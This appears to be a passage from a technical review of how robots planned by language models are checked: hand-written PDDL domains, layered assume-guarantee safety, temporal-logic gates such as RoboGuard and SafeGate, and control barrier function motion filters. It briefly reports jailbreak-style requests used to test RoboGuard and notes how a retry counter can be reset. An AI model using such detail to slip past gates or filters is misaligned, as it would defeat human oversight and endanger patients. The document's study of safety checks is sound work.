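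The researchers wrote the domain by hand, and the language model writes only the problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the model specifies an impossible goal, the search finds no plan and the arm stays still. But Fast Downward will produce a valid plan to fetch the wrong vial if that is the vial the model specified. The system therefore shows the plan to an operator, who can approve it or ask for changes before anything moves.

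The team compared this design with one in which the language model chose directly from a restricted set of tools. Over 13 tasks and 65 trials, the direct version succeeded every time and the translating version 91% of the time, because the model sometimes wrote faulty PDDL. Such failures are fairly harmless because they produce no plan, but the trials could not show that the solver made the robot safer, since the direct version made no mistakes for it to prevent. The solver's guarantee also covers only the plan. A second agent, built on the same language-model framework, converts the plan into calls to the robot's software, and Fast Downward does not check that conversion.

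Faulty PDDL is more common when the model has to write more of it. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that 49% of the problems from one earlier pipeline failed syntax checks, most often because actions referred to conditions that did not exist or had badly formed names. PDDLCoder lets the model repeatedly test and repair its files. In one comparison using DeepSeek v4 Flash, planning directly worked better than every translating system except PDDLCoder, although this ranking did not always hold for other models. Writing the domain by hand avoids many of these errors, but *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) describes the effort of formalising such knowledge as substantial and predicts that some applications will always lack some of the information. Translation is therefore most attractive where the actions are few and stable, as in a pharmacy, and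 where a refusal does much less harm than a wrong action.

### Does a robot need three separate checks?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer can make a language-model agent safe, because a valid plan can still serve the wrong goal or fail in a room that has changed. They propose certifying intent, environment and dynamics at separate stages, since the information needed for each becomes available at a different time. A user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and the user's permissions before the robot observes anything. An operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified to act in its surroundings. A functional layer checks forces and distances during motion. Each layer has a contract specifying what it guarantees, and with what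 probability, if the layer above has met its own contract.

In one example, a care-home robot is told to visit three residents, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods. The user layer rejects a plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer blocks one room where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a dim corridor only at limited speed. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force as it hands over a glass. If moved furniture blocks the way, the functional layer reports the obstacle to the layers above so the system can revise the plan. Any layer can add limits or forbidden zones, and the strictest limit applies.

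If the three layers meet their contracts with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the chance that all three do so is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

In the worst case, the layers' failures never coincide, so the failure rates add up to 0.23 and the chance that every layer succeeds has a lower bound of 0.77. If the operational layer's success rate drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and improving both of the other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73. These inputs are illustrative, and the proposal includes no experiments. Bensalem and colleagues also mistake an upper bound for a better lower bound. They add back the chance that pairs of layers fail together, which gives 0.830, more than the 0.826 they calculate exactly from the same figures.

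The formal argument for three layers requires the system to approve the plan's intent before execution, judge the environment from actual observations, and judge motion while it happens. According to the proof, any design with fewer than three stages either breaks one of these requirements or recreates the three stages inside one component. A single program that checks the request, then the room, then the forces therefore counts as three layers. This makes the claim almost true by definition, and it doesn't settle how many separate programs or computers a robot needs. The argument does support the more modest conclusion that a check at only one time will miss facts that emerge later. For example, a filter on the planner's text cannot detect a chair that somebody moves afterwards.

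Even the modest version has exceptions. Worst-case limits can be practical for some jobs, although the proof rules them out as too conservative. A light robot whose speed and force are always kept low might deliver vials well without reassessing each corridor. The proposed order of checks also suits vial delivery poorly, because the user layer has to approve the robot's intent before any observation, but the robot can confirm that it has the vial the nurse meant only by reading the label at the shelf.

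Bensalem and colleagues give a better practical argument for visible boundaries, which is that they let inspectors measure how often each stage fails. They acknowledge that successive checks add delay, that someone must re-estimate the failure rates whenever the model changes, and that a layer which blocked every action could still be certified as safe.

### The vial, decision by decision

The division below is one reasonable answer for the hospital robot, and another hospital might choose differently.

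| Decision | Responsible layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which vial | The planner proposes; a gate compares the barcode with the prescription; a nurse or pharmacist confirms | The request needs interpretation, but the match is checkable and a wrong drug can do permanent harm |
| Which route | A conventional path planner, using a map on which staff have marked closed areas | The problem is geometric, and the language model only needs to name the destination |
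| Speed near people | A safety filter in the motion controller | People move faster than the planner replies, and sensors can measure distance and speed |
| Grip force | The gripper's own controller, within an engineer's limit | Glass can slip or break within milliseconds, and the limit is a single number |
| Emergency stop | The stop circuit, which anyone nearby can trigger | It has to work even when all the software above it has failed |

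The planner can still influence the layers below. If the nurse says the vial is fragile, the planner might request a slower speed or a gentler grip. A sensible rule lets it tighten a limit but never loosen one, so a misunderstanding delays the task and perhaps causes a failed grasp.

The choice of vial needs the most care. Suppose the nurse asks for "the usual one for bed 12" and the planner looks up bed 21. If the gate takes the prescription from the planner, the wrong vial will pass the barcode check. The gate has to get the patient's identity independently of the planner, such as from a wristband scan or the nurse's own entry in the pharmacy system.

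### Where people come in

People make several of these decisions before the robot moves, when they write the limits, mark the map and choose the skills. The nurse can then review the plan, as the operator does in Sangchai and colleagues' system. Review works best when the plan is short and in terms she uses. A nurse who approves forty correct plans a day may well stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask her to confirm only the steps that are hard to undo.

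The user also needs a way to interrupt the arm. In the same study, the arm stops an average of 1.41 seconds after somebody says "stop". An arm moving at 250 mm/s would travel about 35 centimetres in that time, so a voice command can supplement a stop button but shouldn't replace one. The arm resumes when the user says "okay", a word that somebody in a busy ward could easily say to a colleague.

A handover is more demanding than an interruption because someone must take over a partly finished job. When the gate in MedVLA rejects a step, the robot stops, checks its hardware, sounds an alarm and passes control to the operator. Xie and colleagues consider this safer than letting the robot devise another plan, but that is true only if the robot can remain in a safe state until the operator is ready. If a nurse needs two minutes to reach the robot, it must hold the vial securely for that long without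 blocking a fire door or letting a refrigerated drug get too warm.

When an operator takes over after a failed check, she needs to know what the robot is carrying, which steps it has completed and which check failed. She also needs controls she has practised with. The software must cancel any waiting commands, or the robot may resume the old plan when she releases the controls. She should have to hand control back deliberately, after the system has rescanned the scene.

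A handover can be partial. In Bensalem and colleagues' scheme, the operational layer sets the robot's level of autonomy, the actions it may take and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint. If a robot's label reader fails, the layer could stop it from collecting drugs but still let it drive, so that it brings the nurse an empty tray instead of waiting in the pharmacy.

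## How does a rule-based gate decide whether a planned step may run?

The barcode check on the vial is one of several checks that a gate would run, usually in a fixed order. Suppose the planner proposes "deliver(vial 4471, ward 3, 0.8)", meaning that the robot should take the vial to ward 3 at up to 0.8 metres a second. The gate might proceed as follows:

1. Parse the text into a skill name and parameters, and block anything that does not fit the format.
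2. Look up the skill. "Deliver" has to be on the robot's list.
3. Check each parameter. Ward 3 has to exist, and 0.8 has to be within the speed limit.
4. Check the preconditions against the robot's current state. A delivery requires the vial to be in the gripper.
5. Check any rules about order, which depend on what the robot has already done and what else is in the plan.
6. Pass the step to the motion controller if every check succeeds, and otherwise block it. If the robot cannot safely stay where it is, such as in a fire doorway, send it to a safe state as well.

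A gate can also check a whole plan before the robot moves, but then it has to predict what each step will change. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a gate of this kind for household robots, written in about 250 lines of Python. As in a PDDL domain, each action a has preconditions, pre(a), and effects, eff(a). The gate starts from the present state, σ₀, and works through the plan:

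pre(aₜ) must hold in σₜ₋₁; then σₜ = eff(aₜ)(σₜ₋₁)

The state has five entries: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. The gate stops at the first failure and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick" when the plan tells the robot to pick up an object it has not yet found. Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, while the language model took several seconds to write one.

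Across 38 simulated tasks and four language models, the gate blocked 206 actions. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other checks. Planners that already organised their work more carefully had smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe, but their leading example, taking a potato from a closed fridge, would probably fail without hurting anyone.

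### Rules about order

A precondition concerns a single moment. A rule such as "do not enter the isolation room until disinfected" concerns a sequence, so the gate needs some memory of what has happened. It could store the robot's whole history, but for this rule a finite-state machine is enough. Such a machine has a fixed set of states, is in one of them at a time, and uses a table to find the next state after each event. The isolation rule needs three states:

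| Current state | Robot disinfects | Robot enters the isolation room | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Disinfected | Violation | Not disinfected |
| Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

No event leads out of the violation state, because disinfecting afterwards does not undo the entry.

Now suppose the planner proposes this plan:

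1. Collect the vial.
2. Enter the isolation room.
3. Disinfect.

Each step is acceptable by itself because the robot has all three skills, the vial is on the shelf and the door is open. The gate runs the plan through the machine, starting from "not disinfected". Collecting the vial leaves the state unchanged. Entering the room would lead to "violation", so the gate blocks the plan at step 2 without checking step 3. If the planner swaps the last two steps, the machine reaches "disinfected" before the robot enters, and the plan passes.

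Checking the whole plan in advance lets the gate refuse it before the robot moves. If the gate checks each step only as it comes up, the robot stops outside the isolation room with a vial in its gripper.

Drawing a table for every rule becomes laborious, especially when rules combine. Engineers often write the rules in linear temporal logic instead, and software converts the formulas into a machine. This logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (→). G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The isolation rule could be:

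¬enter U disinfected

This formula has a flaw, because U also requires the second event to happen at some point. A robot that spent the whole day in the pharmacy, neither disinfecting nor going near the isolation room, would break the rule. The weaker operator W removes that requirement:

¬enter W disinfected = (¬enter U disinfected) or G ¬enter

The table above matches this version, which still restricts only the first entry. A robot that disinfects in the morning can therefore go in and out until evening without disinfecting again. A hospital would probably want the state to return to "not disinfected" whenever the robot leaves a contaminated area.

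The gate can enforce some rules only when the planner declares the job finished. If a robot must eventually disinfect after leaving a room, no earlier step breaks the rule, because the robot can still disinfect later. The gate must reject the declaration if the robot has not yet done so. In an example from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), the language model declared the task finished after the robot had put a book on a shelf. The gate rejected the declaration because the rules also required the robot to deliver some mail and visit the television.

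### When the gate does not know

The isolation example assumes that the gate can check whether the robot has disinfected. If the disinfection unit has lost its connection, the gate cannot evaluate that condition as true or false. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives such conditions a third value, "undecided", and treats them according to whether the robot can reverse the step. A reversible step may run if some preconditions are undecided, but not if any are false. An irreversible step may run only after measurements have confirmed every precondition. Inventory records and assertions in the planner's output do not count as measurements.

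The simulated lunar rover may therefore reach for a spare part at its recorded location, since finding the slot empty would waste only a few seconds. It must wait for ground control's approval before pulling a module out of a live power unit, because doing so would ruin the connector. By the same rule, the vial robot could drive towards the isolation ward while the disinfection unit was offline, but could not enter the ward.

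In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the rover never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, while a rule that always acted on its assumptions did so in 7% of trials. Huang and colleagues had already proved that the rover would never make this error if its sensors were right, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows the proof. A wrong sensor reading reported with high confidence would break the guarantee. The trials are more informative about delay. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run of the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verified everything before every action.

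### How much a language model still decides

A gate can check a plan by fixed rules and still depend on a language model if the model supplies the rules. In the simplest designs, it supplies none. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, check a mobile robot's "move" commands against its lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to obstacles all round. A move of length d may run if

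l(θ) − |d| ≥ D for every direction θ within an angle r of the heading

Here l(θ) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in direction θ, and D is a safety margin. With a margin of 300 millimetres and a wall 900 millimetres ahead, the robot may move 500 millimetres but not 700. The rule uses a single scan, so it does not account for a person who steps in front of the robot afterwards. Turns always pass because the designers consider them inherently safe, which is reasonable for a compact robot but not for one with an outstretched arm.

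The safety chip that Yang and colleagues built in 2023 uses a language model to prepare the rules. A person states the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. After that, the finite-state machine alone decides whether an action may run. When it refuses one, the language model only explains the refusal to the planner.

Rules fixed in advance may not suit a building where people and objects move about. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which writes specific rules while the robot works. Its designers configure it with general ones, such as "do not physically harm anyone". In the first stage, a separate language model reads these along with a description of the robot and its current map, and writes formulas about particular places and objects. For a doorway that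 the robot should not obstruct, it might write:

G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

Whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later leave. This model does not receive the user's request, so the request cannot cause it to drop a rule. In the second stage, conventional software turns the formulas into a finite-state machine and runs the proposed plan through it.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the second stage as constructing a safe plan that keeps as much of the original as possible. Their published algorithm simply returns the original plan if it passes and only the safety formula if it fails. A formula such as "never go to this person" rules out an action without choosing another, so something else has to decide what the robot does next, even if the robot only stands still.

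*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which uses a language model to check each command for ways it could injure or distress someone, exceed the robot's abilities or leave a danger behind. SafeGate then tries to match each hazard to a human-written template that draws on an international safety standard for personal care robots. Finally, it applies a fixed series of rules to decide whether the command may run. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, defers to a person if a hazard has no template or essential information is missing, and authorises the command otherwise.

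For each authorised command, SafeGate assembles a task safety contract from the templates. The contract contains invariants, which must hold throughout the task; guards, which must hold before particular actions; and abort conditions, which halt the robot immediately. If the robot is bringing hot coffee, a guard might require the recipient to be sitting down before the handover. SafeGate checks a predicted run of the plan against the contract, then checks again before and after each real action.

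| Gate | Test setting | Result | Language model's part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement check (Zhang and colleagues) | Finding an object in a simulator and a laboratory | No separate figure for the gate | None |
| Safety chip (Yang and colleagues) | 20 simulated household tasks; two tasks on a Spot robot | Runs with no broken rule: 56% with the rules only in the prompt, 100% with the gate (simulator); 34% and 100% (robot) | Drafts the formulas, which an expert checks in advance |
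| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated settings; 35 on a wheeled robot | Unsafe plans executed: 92.3% without the gate, 2.3% with it (simulator); 100% and 0% (robot) | Writes the formulas during the run, with no expert check |
| SafeGate (Obi and colleagues) | 230 written commands; 30 hazardous simulated scenes | Accepted no unsafe commands and 92.8% of safe ones; blocked all 30 scenes | Lists the hazards in each command |

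Zhang and colleagues report a 325% improvement, but for a larger framework that includes a defensive prompt and a memory of earlier steps. The figure also averages relative changes in measures as different as distance travelled and text processed. In their tests on a real robot, they varied only the defensive prompt. These results don't show how many collisions the lidar rule prevented.

The safety chip's perfect scores follow almost by definition, because no action that breaks a rule can pass if the formulas are right and the gate has the true state of the room. Without the expert check, the share of runs with no broken rule fell to 84% in one set of simulated tests and 94% in the other, which is a fair indication of how much mistranslation weakens the gate. The poor result for rules in the prompt comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably do better. The more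 lasting finding is that the gate, with checked formulas, still let the robot complete 98% of its tasks.

RoboGuard's 92.3% comes from requests that testers had prepared specifically to overcome the planner's own training. When they asked plainly for the same harmful actions, the planner refused nearly 99% of the time without any gate. These figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. RoboGuard let every safe task through, in simulation and on the real robot. There were no failures in 35 trials on the real robot, which by the rule of three supports only a failure rate below about 9%. The trials were also not fully independent, since they consisted of seven behaviours in five wordings each.

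The logic enforces whatever formulas it receives, so RoboGuard's remaining failures come mostly from faulty formulas. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the rule-writing model from reasoning step by step, unsafe executions in a simulated office rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rules also depend on what is in the robot's map. In one trial, the robot's task was to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard had no rule about people until the robot saw a person and added them to the map. RoboGuard then blocked the next step.

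SafeGate accepted no unsafe commands, but neither did GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash when given the same commands and asked directly for a verdict. The two models accepted only 52% and 12% of the safe commands, respectively, so SafeGate's templates and fixed rules mostly reduced needless refusals. All 30 simulated scenes were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have done equally well in them.

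Obi and colleagues also ran RoboGuard on their 230 commands, and it accepted 39% of the unsafe ones. Many of these tests depended on missing information, such as what a bottle contained, and RoboGuard has no way to defer. The gap between 39% and 2.3% suggests that results for such gates depend heavily on who chooses the hazards.

### After a refusal

Asking the planner again is the easiest response to a refused step, and it works best when the gate explains the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a model given only a refusal is likely to choose something similar, so their system adds the broken rule and the reason to the prompt. This method suits mistakes such as a malformed command or a missed disinfection step.

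To repair a plan without replacing all of it, SAGE divides it into sub-goals and, after a failure, has the model rewrite only the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal. In tests with one deliberate failure per task, every method recovered every time, but SAGE's repairs took an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned everything. In SAGE's published repair procedure, the gate checks the model's first attempt. If that attempt fails, the model revises it once and the procedure returns the revision unchecked, so the gate has to run again before the robot moves. For the isolation room, a few lines of fixed code could repair the plan by moving "disinfect" ahead of "enter".

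Replanning cannot help when the rules forbid the task itself. In three tests with contradictory instructions, the safety chip aborted, whereas planners with the rules only in their prompts continued and broke them. Once SafeGate's monitor has halted the robot, it rejects every later action. Huang and colleagues use a hold that identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy relying on the rover's verified knowledge could perform it during the rest of the mission. This information makes the hold far more useful to a maintenance engineer than a stop without an explanation.

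Handing a decision to a person makes sense when they have information that the robot lacks. If the contents of the bottle are unknown, for example, SafeGate returns a specific question. If a hazard has no template, an answer is not enough, and someone has to write the template. The robot can do other work while it waits. In one lunar repair, approval from Earth takes about five minutes, and the rover meanwhile removes a failed module from a unit that has already lost power. Similarly, the vial robot could collect its vial while a nurse decides whether it may enter the room.

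### How a limit ends the loop

If the planner always picks the most likely next word and the gate's refusal adds nothing to its prompt, it will keep proposing the same step. Adding feedback to the prompt makes an exact repeat less likely, but the planner may still alternate between two plans that break different rules.

The usual remedy is a limit on rejections. Zhang and colleagues allow three retries and then mark the mission as failed. Their model took roughly 5 to 7 seconds to reply, so three retries could use 15 to 21 seconds of a 100-second trial. Higher limits took longer and helped only marginally. *DiMuRe* (2026) describes a stricter recovery system, which may call its last-resort planner only once per task, and only if enough of the task's step budget remains.

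A limit also makes the robot safer. Suppose each new proposal has a 1% chance of being dangerous in a way the gate misses, and the gate blocks all the others. The chance that a dangerous step gets through within n proposals is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For one proposal and three retries this is about 4%. After 100 proposals it is 63%.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a controller that limits consecutive retries of the same action. If the robot tries an action, fails, writes a log entry and tries again, the log entry resets the counter to zero, so the loop can continue indefinitely. Counting all rejections during a task prevents this, as long as the planner cannot restart the task.

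A gate can also prevent repeated guesses. Huang and colleagues' system records each unverified assumption behind a failed step and requires the rover to check it before relying on it again. Because the number of assumptions is finite, the process provably ends if the planner is good enough and every valid action works. On some missions, however, the rover tracks 355 facts, which raises the proven bound above 1,400 planner calls, so the software also has a separate cap on calls.

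*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) ends the loop in the opposite way, by removing a rule once the planner has violated it more than a fixed number of times. This is sensible for the efficiency rules that a language model writes for the system, such as not making a second wooden pickaxe in the game Minecraft. But if the same method were applied to the isolation room, repeated violations would remove the rule restricting entry, and the robot could then go in.

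## How does a safety filter correct motion in real time?

A gate checks a step before it runs, but a step such as "approach the tissue" can last several seconds. During that time the skill sends a stream of motion commands, and the tissue may shift. A safety filter checks each command and corrects only those that would take the machine outside its limits.

### Fixed limits

The simplest filters compare a command or a sensor reading with a fixed number. A speed limit scales down any command that exceeds it, a workspace limit blocks motion outside a permitted box, and a force limit stops the tool when it presses too hard. Many designers also limit acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limit each joint of a research arm to a speed of 1.25 to 2 rad/s, an acceleration of 10 rad/s² and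 a jerk of 400 rad/s³.

For robots that may touch people, the filter limits the energy of the impact, ½mv². The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap against something, and 0.001 joules near an eye. If the moving part has an effective mass of 1 kilogram, these limits allow speeds of up to about 730, 170 and 45 mm/s.

A speed limit that tightens gradually as the tool approaches the tissue works better than a fixed speed limit or a fixed boundary. A fixed speed limit low enough for the last few millimetres slows the whole approach. A fixed boundary does nothing until the tool reaches it. A tool travelling at 20 mm/s that can brake at 100 mm/s² needs 2 mm to stop, so with a boundary 1 mm from the tissue, it would come to rest 1 mm inside the tissue.

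### The control barrier function

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a general way to build such a limit. It starts from a model of how the machine moves:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The state, x, lists quantities such as joint angles and speeds, and ẋ is its rate of change. The command, u, comes from the skill or network above. The function f gives the motion without any command, such as an arm sagging under its own weight, and g gives the effect of the command.

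The designer then writes a formula, h(x), for the margin to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. As the machine moves, the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u]

where the gradient, ∇h(x), measures how much h changes with each entry in the state.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside its safe set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the edge. That condition places no restriction on the approach, so a tool could arrive at the edge at full speed and then have to stop instantly. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict, since the tool could never move closer to the tissue. The barrier condition is a compromise:

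ḣ ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the gain γ, which is a positive number. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero. Even if every command shrinks the margin as fast as allowed, the margin falls only as h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside the safe set, h is negative and the condition requires the margin to grow, which brings the machine back. Ames and colleagues allow γh to be replaced by any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

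If every state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the machine in the safe set if it always chooses such a command and its commands change without abrupt jumps. The proof also requires that the gradient of h is never zero on the edge of that set.

### A tool near tissue

Suppose a tool must stay at least 1 mm from tissue and the gain is 2 per second. If d is the distance in millimetres, the margin is h = d − 1. Approaching at speed v reduces the margin at the same speed, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes

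v ≤ 2(d − 1)

| Distance from tissue | Margin | Highest approach speed | Result of a 20 mm/s command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm/s | Unchanged |
| 5 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm/s | Cut to 8 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm/s | Cut to 2 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 0 | 0 | Stopped |
| 0.8 mm | −0.2 mm | None | Retreats at 0.4 mm/s |

If a surgeon keeps commanding 20 mm/s from 5 mm away, the tool is 2 mm away after about 0.7 seconds and 1.07 mm away after 2 seconds.

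A higher gain makes the approach faster but requires stronger brakes. Because the speed falls in proportion to the margin, the tool has to decelerate at γv, the gain times the speed. With a gain of 2 per second, a tool moving at 20 mm/s has to brake at 40 mm/s². With a gain of 10 per second, it could keep its full speed until it was 3 mm from the tissue, but would then have to brake at 200 mm/s², twice what the brakes in this example can supply. The highest gain those brakes can support at 20 mm/s is 5 per second.

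### Finding the nearest permitted motion

A tool usually moves sideways as well as forwards, so many different commands can satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the request, u₀, by solving this problem in every cycle:

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −γh(x)

Here ‖u − u₀‖ is the size of the change to the command. This problem is a quadratic program, because it minimises a square under a constraint that is linear in u. Such problems are quick to solve, and with a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a short formula.

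Suppose the tool is 5 mm from the tissue and the surgeon asks for 20 mm/s towards it and 15 mm/s along its surface. The filter substitutes the nearest permitted command, which is 8 mm/s towards the tissue and 15 mm/s along it. It keeps the speed along the surface because changing it would depart further from the request without improving the safety margin. However, the tool now travels at about 28 degrees to the surface instead of 53, so it leaves the requested path.

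Several parts of a robot arm can hit things, and each can have its own constraint in the same program. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and solves the resulting program in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Related methods for surgical robots include a filter called SSP and virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that keep a tool out of a region or on a path.

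### What the guarantee assumes

Like the Simplex guarantee, this one depends on an accurate model of the machine. The tissue example assumes that the tool moves at exactly the commanded speed, but many robots take a force or torque as their command, which changes the speed only gradually. The command then has no immediate effect on ḣ, only on ḧ, the rate at which ḣ changes. Ames and colleagues deal with this by a condition on ḧ:

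ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0

The gains p₁ and p₂ are positive numbers. This version's safety guarantee holds only if the tool's approach speed is no more than p₁h when the filter starts. With p₁ at 2 per second, a tool that starts 5 mm from the tissue and approaches at 20 mm/s is outside the guarantee.

The distance measurements must also be accurate. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 1.5 mm, the tool can press half a millimetre into the tissue while the calculated margin remains positive. If the tissue rises towards the tool at 3 mm/s, every speed in the table falls by 3 mm/s, so a tool 2 mm away must retreat at 1 mm/s instead of approaching at 2 mm/s.

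The theory assumes the command changes continuously, but a computer holds each command for a full cycle. If the cycle lasts T seconds, a tool moving at the highest permitted speed keeps a fraction 1 − γT of its margin after each cycle. At 1,000 cycles a second, it loses 0.2% of the margin per cycle. If the filter ran only once a second, a tool 5 mm from the tissue would travel at 8 mm/s for the full second and end up 3 mm inside it.

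The motors must also be strong enough to carry out the corrected command. Where they may not be, Ames and colleagues choose an evasive manoeuvre and define h as the smallest margin the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre immediately. For the tool, the manoeuvre is to brake, and the margin becomes

h = d − 1 − v²/(2a)

where a is the braking deceleration. At 20 mm/s and 5 mm from the tissue, the margin is 2 mm instead of 4. This is much like the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture, with braking as the fallback.

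Finally, the filter needs at least one command that satisfies every constraint. Suppose the tool must stay 1 mm from tissue in front and behind, and has 0.25 mm to spare on each side. If the tissue in front advances at 3 mm/s, the front constraint requires the tool to retreat at 2.5 mm/s or more, but the rear constraint allows only 0.5 mm/s. No command satisfies both. Agarwal's software then runs the original command unfiltered and logs the event, so the arm loses its protection when its motion is most constrained. Stopping, or a retreat that engineers have checked in advance, would usually be a better default. Agarwal accepts that the deployed system does not meet the conditions of the proof and treats its reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

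### VLSA: a filter beneath a vision-language-action model

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that adds a barrier function filter to vision-language-action models without retraining them. AEGIS must find an obstacle before it can calculate a distance. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A second network locates that object in the image, and depth cameras turn the region into a cloud of points. The software discards outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. It places another ellipsoid around the gripper, and the barrier function h is the distance between the two.

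The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the model's time. It contains no language model, but it protects the robot only from the obstacle that a language model has identified.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding obstacles to 16 existing household tasks. In half the scenes the obstacle is near the target, and in the rest it blocks the way. There are 1,600 runs in all, and a run can count as a success even if the robot hits something. The motions came from π0.5, a model made by the company Physical Intelligence. These are the results when the model controlled both the position and the orientation of the gripper:

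| Group of tasks | Runs without a collision: no filter → filter | Task completed: no filter → filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (varied layouts) | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal (varied instructions) | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object (varied targets) | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long (several stages) | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

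The filter mostly helped the robot finish, because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the target. It did not help on the long tasks, and Hu and colleagues observed that it could push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, after which the model behaved erratically.

About three runs in ten still had a collision, even though the filter was proven to prevent them. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the software trimmed away part of the right one. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things. Hu and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, but they present those trials as video, without success rates.

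Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran VLSA with stricter collision detection, a faster controller and the correct obstacle supplied in advance. VLSA avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs and completed the task without a collision in 54.4%. On the long tasks, the filter raised success from 39.5% to 45.0%, so the earlier fall may depend on the test conditions.

Their own filter builds a map of occupied space from depth sensors, so nobody has to name the obstacles. It computes a smooth margin that is zero on every surface, and applies the barrier condition at points all over the arm and on any object the arm is holding. It avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs but completed the task safely in only 52.1%, about the same as VLSA. On the Object tasks, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with it, although safe success rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Many of the collisions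 it prevented were in runs that then failed for another reason. In some, the model left its intended path and tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

### InteR-VLA: when the arm is safe but the task fails

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem on a real Franka arm. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket in one task and close a drawer in the other, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The filter used the same barrier method as VLSA. The researchers tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs per condition.

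They suspected that the trouble came from the training demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through the task. If every demonstration follows the direct path, the model has no examples of what to do after the filter has pushed the arm off it. They therefore trained each model on 50 basic demonstrations and 150 more, and varied only the additional ones:

- Ordinary demonstrations followed the direct path, with obstacles in view but not in the way.
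- Varied demonstrations had no obstacles and followed curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- Avoidance demonstrations had an obstacle in the way, and the person steered over it or round either side.

The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed the task.

| Task and model | Ordinary training, no filter | Ordinary training, filter | Varied training, filter | Avoidance training, filter |
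|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

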